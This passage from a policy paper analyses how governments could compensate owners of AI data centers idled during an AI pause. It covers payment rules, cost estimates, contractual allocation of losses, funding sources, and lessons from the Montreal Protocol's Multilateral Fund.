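| Lost book value, as in Alberta's coal exit | 1.5 × ($28 billion ÷ 5 + $12 billion ÷ 20) | $9.3 billion |
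| 75% of past revenue, as in Germany's November aid | 0.75 × 1.5 × $12 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Lost profit, as in Germany's lignite reserve | 1.5 × ($12 billion − $1 billion) | $16.5 billion |

An owner who claimed under all four rules would receive $43.05 billion, more than the site cost to build. The payments overlap because the rules measure the same loss in different ways. In a normal year the owner has $11 billion left after avoidable costs. Of this, $2.5 billion covers standing costs, $6.2 billion replaces the value that the site loses as it ages, and $2.3 billion is profit in the everyday sense. Over 18 months these parts come to $3.75 billion, $9.3 billion and $3.45 billion, which add up to the $16.5 billion of lost profit. A state that paid both lost profit and standing costs would therefore pay the standing costs, including interest, twice.

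Compensation could cover both standing costs and lost book value, a total of $13.05 billion, since interest and the ageing of the chips are separate costs. Officials would have to count the interest on the owner's loans but not repayments of the principal. The principal bought the chips, so the depreciation payment already covers it.

The choice of rule also favours some owners over others. Paying standing costs helps a company that borrowed to buy its chips much more than one that paid cash and has no interest to claim. Paying for lost book value favours owners who write their chips off quickly. The payment rises to $11.4 billion if the owner writes them off over four years and falls to $7.9 billion over six. An owner whose chips were four and a half years old when the order came would have $2.8 billion of chip value left to claim, and would receive $3.7 billion including the buildings.

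A payment based on past revenue can overcompensate the owner when rental prices are falling. Suppose the site's revenue would have dropped by 20% a year, to $9.6 billion in the first year of the order and $3.84 billion in the six months after that. Lost profit is then only $11.9 billion, while the payment based on past revenue is still $13.5 billion. The $13.05 billion payment for standing costs and depreciation also exceeds lost profit, so under either rule the owner would be better off idle than running. Lost profit should therefore cap payments under the other three rules, much as Denmark reduced its payments to mink farms that had been losing money.

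Officials writing a revenue rule would also have to specify whose revenue counts. If a company ran its own models on the site and earned $100 billion a year from them, 75% of 18 months' revenue would be $112.5 billion, almost three times the cost of the site. Officials could avoid this by basing the payment on the rent an outside customer would have paid for the same chips.

### From one site to a country

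Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power, including cooling and other overheads. The servers would use about 23 GW of that. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and that share of the 23 GW is about 17 GW.

More recent data suggest a larger total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The list has since grown to 96 sites with 15.1 GW of server power. If these also hold 44%, the world has about 34 GW and the United States about 26 GW. The ten added sites probably raise the share above 44%, which would lower the total. However, untracked sites may have older chips that use more electricity for the same work, which would raise it.

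Multiplying the example by these two figures gives the following American bills for 18 months:

| Rule | 17 GW | 26 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Standing costs | $64 billion | $98 billion |
| Lost book value | $158 billion | $242 billion |
| 75% of past revenue | $230 billion | $351 billion |
| Lost profit | $281 billion | $429 billion |

Lost profit would equal 0.8% to 1.3% of a year's US GDP. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or roughly 2% of GDP.

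These bills are probably too high for older chips, because a gigawatt of them earns less than a gigawatt of new ones and has less book value left. The bills could be too low for the newest sites if those rent for more than $12 billion. Standing costs would be lower where the owner paid in cash. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If their share of American compute were the same, they could claim about $200 billion to $305 billion of the lost profit.

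An order covering only the companies that build the most advanced models would cost less. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top laboratories today, though OpenAI and Anthropic could take a much larger share within a few years.

### If every competitor stops too

The $16.5 billion figure applies only if the owner never recovers the 18 months. If the pause also stops new chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would largely do, the owner may get most of that time back.

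Suppose the chips have four years of work left both when the order begins and when it ends. The owner pays $3.75 billion in standing costs while it waits. It then earns the $8.5 billion a year, after running costs, that it would have earned anyway, but 18 months later. At an interest rate of 6%, the delay costs about $2.5 billion. The total loss is roughly $6.2 billion instead of $16.5 billion, or $7.1 billion if the buildings have aged in the meantime.

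Phillips-Robins and colleagues provide a rough check on this, although they studied slow construction rather than shutdowns. In their model, opening a 100-megawatt American site 18 months late reduces its value by $877 million, or about $8.8 billion for a gigawatt. The owner in their model has not yet bought the chips, so it has less money tied up than the owner of an idle site, but they also assume about twice as much revenue at the start. In both calculations, the delay costs the owner far less than the revenue the site misses.

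The government could not know at the start of an order how well the chips would hold their value. It could pay standing costs each month and settle the rest after the restart, when rental prices would show how much the chips could still earn. If the chips had lost 18 months of working life, the owner would receive the other $12.75 billion. Waiting for that payment would be hard on a company that had loans to repay, so the government might also have to advance the money for depreciation.

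Some people argue that a shared slowdown would cost the companies nothing. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post proposing a deal between the United States and China to limit new data centers, argues that AI capabilities are already far beyond what businesses can absorb. Each company keeps spending because it would fall behind if it alone slowed down, so an enforced agreement would leave them all better off, since spending would slow and revenue could catch up.

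This argument may hold for future spending, but it is a weak reason to pay the owner of an idle site less. The post is about limiting new construction, which leaves existing sites running and earning. An idled owner has already bought its chips and loses the revenue that was supposed to catch up with that spending. Suppose it also avoids spending $10 billion on new chips that it would have needed only to keep pace with rivals. It saves about $0.8 billion in interest if it has to buy them 18 months later, and the full $10 billion only if that competition never resumes.

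Demand in 2026 doesn't suggest excess capacity, either. Facilities Dive reports that vacancy in the main data center markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of the year, even though supply had grown by a third. Continuations also expects a slowdown to trigger a fall in share prices, so investors evidently wouldn't see the slowdown as a gain at first.

### If some sites stay open

When a government idles only part of the country's compute, customers of the closed sites compete for space in the open ones. Prices could rise to around the $50 billion that some buyers already pay for large blocks of compute at short notice. At that price, an open one-gigawatt site would earn an extra $57 billion over 18 months if its costs stayed the same.

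If an idle owner could claim the same price, its lost profit would be $73.5 billion instead of $16.5 billion, so compensation should use prices from before the order.

Large companies will often own both idle and open sites. Suppose a company has two identical sites, one idle and one open, and loses $11 billion a year on the idle one. If the annual rent from the open one rises from $12 billion to $23 billion, the company as a whole has lost nothing. A scheme that assessed each site separately would still pay it $16.5 billion for the idle one. Officials should therefore calculate the loss for the whole corporate group and subtract what its open sites gained.

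These gains might not go to the owner of the open site. If it has promised its capacity to a customer at a fixed price for several years, the customer keeps the benefit and can use the compute or, if the contract allows, resell it. If the contract is short or easy to end, the owner may be able to renegotiate and keep the gains itself. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If SpaceX's machines stayed on while others were shut down, SpaceX could demand a new price within three months.

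The open sites' gains might not cover the idle sites' losses. A 90% cut, the smallest Buterin proposed, would leave nine gigawatts idle for each one open, and those nine would lose $148.5 billion in profit over 18 months. The open gigawatt's extra $57 billion would cover 38% of that. Its rent would have to reach $111 billion a year to cover all of it. If half of all sites were idle, rent of $23 billion a year would be enough.

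### Profit from something too dangerous to allow

A government that idles AI data centers because it thinks they could cause a catastrophe may not want to pay for lost profits, and it has a good argument for refusing. Part of the profit exists because other people bear the risk without being paid for it. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. If the site had a one in 900 chance each year of causing it, the expected damage would be about $11 billion a year, as much as the site earns after avoidable costs. Paying the owner for those earnings would compensate it for no longer being able to impose that risk on others.

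The owner could reply that nobody can measure a chance of one in 900. One expert might put the risk a thousand times lower and another ten times higher, and the compensation would depend almost entirely on which expert the officials believed.

If the state can distinguish the forbidden work from the rest, it can exclude only the forbidden part from compensation. If 30% of the site's income came from training runs that the law now bans, and the owner could not have sold that time for anything else, the lost profit on the remaining 70% would be $11.55 billion. Where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner would probably have to prove the split from its own records.

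At the example's prices, the dispute is also over a small part of the $16.5 billion. Most of that total is money the owner needs to pay its bills and recover what it spent on the site. A government that covered these costs but refused to pay for dangerous profits would withhold $3.45 billion, or 21% of the total. Under Denmark's rule for mink farmers who wanted to reopen, which covered only fixed costs, the government would withhold $12.75 billion.

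Refusing to pay for lost profit would matter far more for the most valuable sites. If the same site rented for $50 billion a year, its costs over the 18 months would still be $13.05 billion, but its profit beyond them would be about $60 billion. It seems fair to pay every owner's costs up to the level of lost profit, and to require owners who want more to show that the work that would have earned it was safe. Courts might disagree if they found that the order was a taking.

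### Whose loss it is

Real sites often have many more parties than the single owner assumed so far. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic is getting more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips from one set of companies and the buildings from another. A special-purpose company, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five other project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to put up the buildings, which they rent to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the space to Anthropic. Google and the chip company Broadcom have promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop.

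To show where the loss falls, this section divides the example site between a landlord, a company that owns the chips, and an AI company that rents them for $12 billion a year. The chip owner pays for electricity and rents the site from the landlord. Two published reports of data center leases each suggest a rent of about $1.9 billion a year for a gigawatt. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) reports $6.7 billion over ten years for more than 360 megawatts, and Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* reports around $7 billion over fifteen years for 250 megawatts.

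The table shows each party's losses over 18 months, in billions of dollars, assuming the landlord saves nothing while the site is idle. The customer's column counts only fees for compute it cannot use.

| Under the contracts | Landlord | Chip owner | Customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent continues, customer stops paying | 0 | 16.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Rent stops, customer stops paying | 2.85 | 13.65 | 0 | 16.5 |
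| Rent continues, customer leaves after 90 days | 0 | 13.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Rent continues, customer keeps paying | 0 | gains 1.5 | 18 | 16.5 |

Contracts shift the loss among the parties without changing its total. In the last row, the chip owner profits from the order because it still collects its fees and no longer buys electricity. If officials handled the claims separately and accepted the largest figure in each column, they would pay $37.35 billion for a loss of $16.5 billion.

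Whether the rent continues will often depend on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from duties it cannot perform because of an event outside its control. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises companies to ask which duty the event prevented, whether the clause excuses rent or only allows more time, and whether relief under one contract carries over to the others. If a government orders the chip owner to switch off its machines, the owner can still pay rent and the landlord can still offer space and power. If the government instead orders the landlord to cut the power, the landlord fails to deliver what the chip owner is paying for. The government's choice of which company to order could therefore shift $2.85 billion from one to the other.

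Tenants can also protect themselves by negotiating termination rights. Leases with the largest cloud companies often run for 15 to 20 years, according to DLA Piper (2025), but tenants increasingly ask for these rights, and several used them or withdrew from large commitments in 2025. Their landlords were left with empty buildings. If a tenant terminated its lease during an idling order, the landlord would lose the rent for the period of the order and perhaps for years afterwards. Compensation for 18 months would not cover the later losses unless the scheme included them.

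Lenders usually have no separate loss as long as their borrower can pay. In the Anthropic deal, the two groups of fixed-rate lenders are due about $1.8 billion in interest a year once the company has borrowed the full amount. A state that paid the chip owner's standing costs would already be covering this interest and should not pay the lenders as well. It could pay the money into an account reserved for the debt so that the owner could not spend it on something else.

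After a default, lenders could normally take the chips and sell them, but few buyers would want machines that they are not allowed to switch on. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom would then have to cover any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to $29 billion. The holders of the other $4.5 billion have no such guarantee and would be repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt, so they have been paid to take more risk. But it would be hard to say how much of the extra interest was for the risk that a government would shut down the site, rather than the general risk of default.

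A guarantee can also shift the loss to a company that neither owns nor rents the building. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) covers one of the sites that Fluidstack rents, in western New York. If Fluidstack goes bankrupt or stops paying rent, Google must generally either take over the lease or pay a fee to end it. For the first six years, Google must take over the lease unless the installed equipment could draw less than half of an agreed amount of power "when in operation". Chips that a government order had switched off would therefore seem to count, and Google could end up paying rent for a building of idle machines. If so, it should receive the compensation for that rent, and the landlord should receive nothing for the months Google covered.

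The simplest protection against double payment is to allow only one claim per site. All the parties would submit their contracts together. Officials would work out the total loss once, divide it according to who bears it, and deduct any money from guarantors or insurers before paying. They would have to use the contracts as they stood before the government announced its plans. Otherwise a landlord that expected no compensation could give its tenant a rent holiday in exchange for a share of the tenant's claim.

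The AI company would lose more than its fees, because it could no longer sell the services that it ran on the chips. If a gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year and costs $12 billion to rent, the lost sales minus rent could reach $132 billion over 18 months, before subtracting the company's other costs. Businesses that depended on its models would also have losses, and so would their customers. A scheme has to limit which losses it covers, and the most practical limit is the site. The state could pay an AI company for fees that it cannot avoid but not for its lost sales. A developer that owned its chips would then receive the market rent for them, like any other owner.

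## Who bears the cost, within a country and between countries

Compensating American owners for an 18-month idling order would cost $64 billion to $429 billion at the example site's prices, depending on the payment rule and the size of the country's computing capacity. The government could raise the money from taxpayers, from the owners or from the companies whose machines stayed on. It could also demand shares or computing time in return. Persuading other countries to contribute would be harder, even though the shutdown would make them safer too. The closest existing example is a fund that has paid developing countries since 1991 to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

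### Taxpayers, owners and the sites left running

General taxation is the fastest source of money, because a government can borrow on the day of the order and repay over decades. It is also easy to defend if the order protects everyone. Standing costs alone would come to roughly $480 to $740 per American household, and lost profit to between $2,100 and $3,200. Much of the money would go to five of the world's richest companies.

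If the government refused to pay, however, the loss would extend beyond those companies' shareholders. Data center companies borrow heavily from private credit funds, according to *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University paper about a possible collapse in AI investment (Ramzanali 2026). These funds lend money on behalf of pension plans, life insurers and retirement savers. If an idling order made the borrowers default, some of the same savers would lose money.

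A levy on owners, collected before any pause, would make the industry finance its own compensation. The example site's owner would have to pay $750 million a year, about 6% of its revenue, for five years to save up $3.75 billion for the site's standing costs. An ordinary insurance fund can charge much less because only a few members have losses at the same time. America's deposit insurance fund, for example, holds less than 2% of the deposits it insures. A broad idling order would affect nearly every owner at once, so a compensation fund would need almost the full sum.

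Levy payments would also tend to lag behind construction. The owner of a site that opened one year before the order would have paid in $750 million and would be entitled to $3.75 billion. The government could instead collect the full $3.75 billion when the owner builds the site, but this would add about 9% to the site's $40 billion cost.

A charge on the sites left running would not require money to be set aside in advance, and it would fall on companies that profit from the shutdown. The Pacific groundfish loan worked this way. Suppose the government pays only standing costs, $2.5 billion a year for each idle gigawatt, and scarcity raises the annual rent of an open gigawatt from $12 billion to $50 billion. The table shows how large the charge on each open gigawatt would have to be.

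| Share of compute idled | Idle gigawatts per open gigawatt | Yearly charge per open gigawatt | Share of the extra rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $2.5 billion | 7% |
| 90% | 9 | $22.5 billion | 59% |
| 99% | 99 | $247.5 billion | 651% |

The charge could therefore cover standing costs at the lower end of the range Buterin proposed, but not at the upper end unless rents rose more than fivefold again. It would also raise little money if the government reserved the remaining machines for hospitals and other public services at the old price. A government cannot easily tax sites in other countries, even if the displaced customers move there.

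### Shares or computing time in return

Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies after a crash, but argues that any relief should give the public a benefit in proportion to the aid, such as shares. In August 2025, the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for grants that it had mostly promised earlier.

The value of such a deal depends on the share price the government uses. Suppose a company was worth $30 billion before the order and $15 billion after it, and the state pays $3.75 billion for new shares. The state would own 11% of the company at the old price and 20% at the new price. The old price is fairer to the other shareholders, because the state's order caused the fall. Shares would also give the state a financial interest in ending the pause early, so an independent body should decide when the machines restart.

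Ramzanali also suggests that the government could buy bankrupt data centers cheaply and turn them into a "public cloud" that rents computing power to researchers and others at a reasonable price. The paper warns public bidders not to push up the price. After an idling order, the price could instead be too low. A state that made a data center worthless and then bought it at auction would get the machines for much less than they were worth before the order, and the former owner would have a good argument that this was a taking.

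It would be simpler for the owner to repay the state in computing time after the restart. At current rent, $3.75 billion would pay for the whole example site for less than four months, or a tenth of it for about three years. Computing time loses value as newer chips appear, so the contract should promise a set dollar value of computing time, priced when it is used, rather than a fixed number of hours.

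These exchanges work only if the state pays voluntarily. If a court finds the order was a taking, the US Constitution entitles the owner to compensation in money, and the government cannot demand shares in return for paying its debt.

### The bailout objection

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that the US government has already begun bailing out the AI industry. It defines a bailout as government giving "financial or other support to a company or industry to prevent its collapse". Its examples include direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers.

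These measures help companies build more computing capacity, whereas compensation would pay them for shutting it down. Compensation would still meet the institute's definition of a bailout if it saved an owner from bankruptcy. People usually object to bailouts because the public pays for a company's own mistakes, but here the government would have caused the loss.

The objection is much stronger if the company was already failing. Ramzanali cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry will invest $5 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years and need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. An owner who expected to miss its share of that revenue might welcome an idling order with full compensation. Denmark's rule for loss-making mink farms would help, because officials would subtract the losses the owner avoided from the compensation.

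The practical reply to the objection is that unpaid owners will fight the order. The lower American estimate of their lost profit is $281 billion, and 1% of that would give them $2.8 billion to spend on lawyers and lobbyists. All companies and interest groups together spent about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024. Officials would also need the owners' help to enforce the order, because owners know where their chips are and how they have been used.

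This is a good reason to pay, but only in exchange for specific promises. Germany, for example, required its nuclear companies to drop their lawsuits as a condition of the settlement. Payment would also work better on some owners than on others. A landlord or a company that rents out chips might accept payment for its standing costs and wait. An AI developer that hoped to earn $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt would be unlikely to stop lobbying in return for $3.75 billion.

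### A $100 billion bill for three groups of countries

A pause that prevented a cross-border disaster would benefit people even in countries without data centers, but the owners who need compensation are in only a few countries. The United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, China about 15% and everyone else about 10%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5% and know of no major AI chip cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

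The United States also has about 26% of world income at market exchange rates, China about 17% and the other countries 57%. Suppose all three groups idle their machines and compensation totals $100 billion. At the example site's cost per gigawatt, the standing costs of the world's 23 to 34 gigawatts over 18 months would be close to this, at $86 billion to $128 billion. The next table shows what each group would contribute, in billions of dollars, and what the United States would receive from abroad.

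| Rule | United States pays | China pays | Others pay | Net transfer to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state pays its own owners | 75 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Shares of world income | 26 | 17 | 57 | 49 |
| Shares of income adjusted for local prices | 15 | 20 | 65 | 60 |

Under the second rule, American owners would receive $75 billion and the American government would pay $26 billion, a net gain of $49 billion for the United States. China would provide $2 billion of that gain and the other countries $47 billion. Adjusting incomes for local prices, as is common when comparing living standards, would increase the bill for poorer countries because their money buys more at home than abroad.

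Few governments could defend the second rule to their voters. People in the third group would pay an average of about $7 each to a country whose average income is roughly nine times theirs. An Indian or Brazilian finance minister would have to explain why Amazon and Microsoft needed the money, and could point out that American companies had created most of the danger and would have kept most of the profits.

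In return, the United States could promise the contributing countries $47 billion worth of computing after the restart. At $12 billion per gigawatt-year, that is almost four gigawatts for a year, or 15 to 23% of a year's output from present US data centers. If some machines stayed on during the pause, it could offer part of their time immediately. It could also give the contributors a vote on when the machines restart, which many governments might value more than the computing.

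A cheaper agreement would have each state pay its own owners and all states share the cost of inspections. The United States would then pay the most, because it has by far the most capacity to switch off. If it refused to pay its own owners until poorer countries contributed, those payments would probably be delayed for a long time.

The income shares in the table are fairly reliable, but the compute shares are rougher because they come from a count of known clusters in May 2025, when Chinese companies disclosed less than American ones. They are also based on where the machines are, not who owns them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds about a quarter of global AI computing power, and some of its data centers are abroad. An agreement would have to specify whether the host country or the owner's home country pays for data centers abroad. Otherwise, each government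 could leave the bill to the other.

### How the ozone fund began

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The original treaty provided no money for developing countries, and China and India refused to join without it.

Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe the argument inside China's government over joining the Montreal Protocol. The chemical industry ministry feared that new factories would have to close, while the planning commission feared slower growth. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted to join, because the treaty banned members from importing CFC-based refrigerators from non-members. The ministries agreed to hold out for financial help.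 China and India then argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost.

They won in 1990, when governments amended the treaty to create the Multilateral Fund, and China ratified the amendment a year later. Developed countries pay into the fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues. Developing countries qualify for grants if they use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs the fund, according to Kelly's 2004 evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*.

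The Multilateral Fund's budget was $160 million for its first three years and is $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Contributions have grown less than the budget. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Decision XXXV/1*, only $525.6 million of the 2024 to 2026 budget is new money from governments, and almost all the rest comes from the previous period.

### What the fund pays for

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty minus any savings. UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents and retraining. It also includes the costs of "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of factories, if the owner does not replace them with other capacity. Officials must first consider whether the factory could make something else, and must check that nobody claims the same cost twice.

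According to the Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995), the fund also does not pay for avoidable improvements to a factory's technology. It reduces grants to factories that export more than 10% of their output to developed countries, and pays nothing if they export more than 70%.

Suppose a factory spends $2 million on new equipment, including $500,000 for a faster production line that it did not need, and then saves $300,000 on materials. Its incremental cost is $1.2 million. If it exports 40% of its output to developed countries, the fund subtracts 30% (the exported share less 10 percentage points) and pays $840,000.

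For an idle data center, the incremental cost would include the standing costs and perhaps the lost life of the chips, minus whatever the owner could earn from the building. Under the export rule, an international fund might be willing to help an Indian company that serves Indian customers, but not a data center in India that sells all its computing to an American AI developer. The developer or its government could compensate that data center's owner.

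### Closing factories in China and India

Most of the fund's early projects helped factories switch to other chemicals, but it also paid producers to close. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million, in yearly instalments, to end CFC production by 2010. India's agreement was worth $82 million, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. Indian producers received money for staying below a production ceiling that fell each year. They made at most 22,588 tonnes in 1999, so the grant was about $3,600 per tonne of yearly production.

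The World Bank managed both programmes, and auditors checked the factories' production. Both countries ended nearly all their CFC production before the deadline, China in 2007 and India in 2008.

China later made a similar agreement for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs but also damage the ozone layer. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) announced up to $380 million to shut down China's industrial HCFC production by 2030. The agreement also required China to retire surplus factories it was not using. This requirement avoids a problem with the fishing buyouts, in which owners kept unused rights and later used them for new boats. A World Bank press release of May 2013 reports that the first $95 million depended on verified annual cuts.

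China's early record shows why the checks were necessary. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above its voluntary target. Industrial ministries collected the figures, and Zhao and Ortolano point out that the ministries had an incentive to overstate how much of these chemicals their factories used, to qualify for larger grants. From 1997 the environment agency asked its local offices to inspect factories and collect separate figures to compare with the ministries' figures. A government receiving international money for idle chips would have the same incentive to exaggerate how many it had been running.

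Even verified closures did not end all production. Several years after the 2010 deadline, scientists noticed that the air contained more CFC-11, a chemical used in foams, than the official figures could explain. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the treaty's expert panel, TEAP (2019), investigated its possible sources. Inspectors had been watching the factories that were paid to close, but the new CFC-11 came from elsewhere. For compute, inspectors would have to look for undeclared sites as well as visit the declared ones, and they could not detect a small cluster of chips by sampling the air.

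### The 1995 cut-off date

In 1995 the fund's committee decided not to pay to convert any factory capacity installed after 28 July that year. That was the last day of a committee meeting, so companies had no time to build more factories before the cutoff. A company could still build a factory afterwards, but would have to convert it at its own expense when the country's production limits tightened.

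A compute agreement could use the day governments announce negotiations as its cut-off date. Owners would qualify for money from an international fund for chips that were already in a running data center that day. They would also have to idle any chips installed later, but would receive nothing from the fund for them. Officials would need a reliable list of the machines in place on the cut-off date, or owners could claim that new chips were old ones.

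The ozone fund has kept to its cut-off date within each family of chemicals but has used a new date for each new family. When governments extended the treaty to HCFCs, they set a new date in September 2007, and the Multilateral Fund has since adopted another for hydrofluorocarbons, a third family. This was reasonable, because a company that bought HCFC equipment in 2000 was following the treaty's advice to give up CFCs. Governments that extended an AI agreement to a new type of chip would have less reason to reset the date, because owners would already know that the agreement was meant to limit computing power.

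### Why the fund would be hard to copy

The ozone fund was cheap compared with AI computing capacity. By December 2025 it had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*. That sum would cover the standing costs of the one-gigawatt example site for about 21 months.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an AI treaty but warns that the CFC industry was far smaller than the AI industry. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. The gap is enormous, although the figures are not directly comparable because the first appears to be a year's sales and the second is the value of a company.

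CFC producers and their customers could also switch to other chemicals, so people could still have refrigerators. No substitute for an idled data center does the same work without the same risk. The ozone fund also moves money from rich countries to poorer ones, whereas dividing the cost of compensating compute owners among countries by income would mostly move money from poorer countries to rich ones. The easiest part of the fund to copy is therefore its support for developing countries, which could go to those with a few data centers. These countries would own some of the 10% in the third group, and paying them would cost the richer members relatively little.

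### Ecuador's appeal for $3.6 billion

Ecuador tried to raise money for a similar purpose without a treaty. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, part of the Amazon rainforest with an exceptional number of species. In return he asked other countries and private donors for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil.

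The United Nations set up a trust fund in 2010, and Ecuador promised to refund contributors if it drilled. By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.5% of the target. Correa abandoned the plan, and the state oil company began production in 2016. Ecuadorians voted in 2023 to stop drilling there, without any international payment.

Any country could benefit from an untouched Yasuní without paying for it, and those that gave nothing faced no penalty. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute partly because other countries might then ask for money to leave their own forests alone. Donors also had to trust future Ecuadorian governments to leave Yasuní untouched, and Ecuador had defaulted on some of its foreign debt in 2008. The ozone fund, by contrast, had fixed contributions, and countries outside the treaty faced trade restrictions.

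A country that idled its data centers and then asked for donations would probably do no better than Ecuador. It could reduce the risk of a shortfall by asking for conditional pledges first. Each government would promise a specific sum, but nobody would have to pay, and no machine would have to stop, until the pledges reached the full amount. Governments would then not have to fear being the only contributor, although each could still hope that the others would reach the total without it.

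### Joining, staying and leaving

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a mutual pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and from spending less on development, and neither loses ground to the other. But each could gain more by secretly continuing development. In the model, a pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

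International payments could help meet that condition, although Gan does not include them. Suppose monitoring costs each country $30 billion, and cooperation is worth $100 billion to one country and $20 billion to the other. The second country would refuse to join. If the first pays it $20 billion, their gains before monitoring costs become $80 billion and $40 billion, so both have a reason to join. The payment should therefore go to whichever country gains least from the pause, which may not be the one with the most data centers.

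The agreement also becomes harder to maintain over time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that started cheating later could catch up faster. In his example, the rival would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Cooperation in this example can hold for almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could not hold at all.

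These numbers depend on assumed values, but they suggest that a fund should pay for inspections first. Governments could also gain time by halting chip production. Idling existing machines alone would not gain time, because a government planning to cheat could switch them back on.

A country might also want to leave an agreement openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty that limits the size of training runs. The fastest construction of a leading AI data center has taken roughly that long, so the remaining members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to build one. An idle data center could restart much sooner. Under an idling agreement, the notice period would therefore protect the other members only if the machines stayed off, and inspectors stayed on site, until it ended.

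Countries that never join the agreement are a separate problem. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign but that others with some ability to build advanced AI may not. Those countries would avoid contributing, still benefit from the extra safety, and attract customers from the idled data centers. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would address this better than larger payments would. A few companies make almost all advanced AI chips, so members could refuse to supply any country that stayed out. Scher proposes such export controls, followed by sanctions if a non-member continues dangerous development.

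### Paying in instalments

Members could have the fund pay owners in monthly instalments, each paid only after inspectors had read the electricity meters and confirmed that the site had stayed off that month. For the example site, standing costs of $3.75 billion over 18 months come to $208 million a month. The fund could hold back a fifth of each payment until the end of the pause, and the owner would lose that money if it restarted the site early or moved chips elsewhere.

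The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund releases an instalment for reducing HCFCs only after it has confirmation that the country has an enforceable system of licences and quotas. It can also reduce later payments for each kilogram by which the country misses its target. A compute fund could similarly require a national chip register and a law against unauthorised restarts before paying anything, and subtract a fixed sum for each machine that inspectors found running.

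The threat of losing an instalment would not by itself keep a profitable site switched off. The example site would earn about $917 million a month after avoidable costs if it restarted, more than four times its monthly payment. Even the reserve, at $500 million after a year, would be less than one month of those earnings. The instalments give the owner enough money to wait and limit what the fund loses if the owner cheats, but deterrence would have to come mainly from fines and the power to cut off electricity.

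The contributors might also fail to pay what they promised. By November 1995, governments had paid only 79% of what they had pledged to the ozone fund since 1991, and the fund had about $1 million left to spend. Countries of the former Soviet bloc, whose economies had collapsed, owed most of the older arrears. Zhao and Ortolano report that Chinese officials feared rich countries would stop paying once they lost interest in the treaty. A similar shortfall would leave about $780 million of the example site's standing costs uncovered over 18 months, and its lenders would still expect payment on time.

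Contributors should therefore deposit money in advance with an institution that no single government controls. A total bill of $100 billion over 18 months comes to $5.6 billion a month, so four months of payments would require a deposit of about $22 billion. If a contributor announced it was leaving, its share of the deposit would cover its payments to owners during Finke's four-month notice period, and the other members would have that long to replace the money or agree on how to restart the machines.

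## How a promise of payment changes behaviour

A company that expects full compensation for an idling order has little reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to build a data center. If it expects no compensation, it may rush to finish its work, hide its machines or move them abroad. Economists have studied both problems since the 1980s, mostly for land that a government might take for a road or restrict to protect wildlife. Evidence about how owners react also comes from chemical plants, forests and bitcoin mines.

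### Why full compensation leads to too much building

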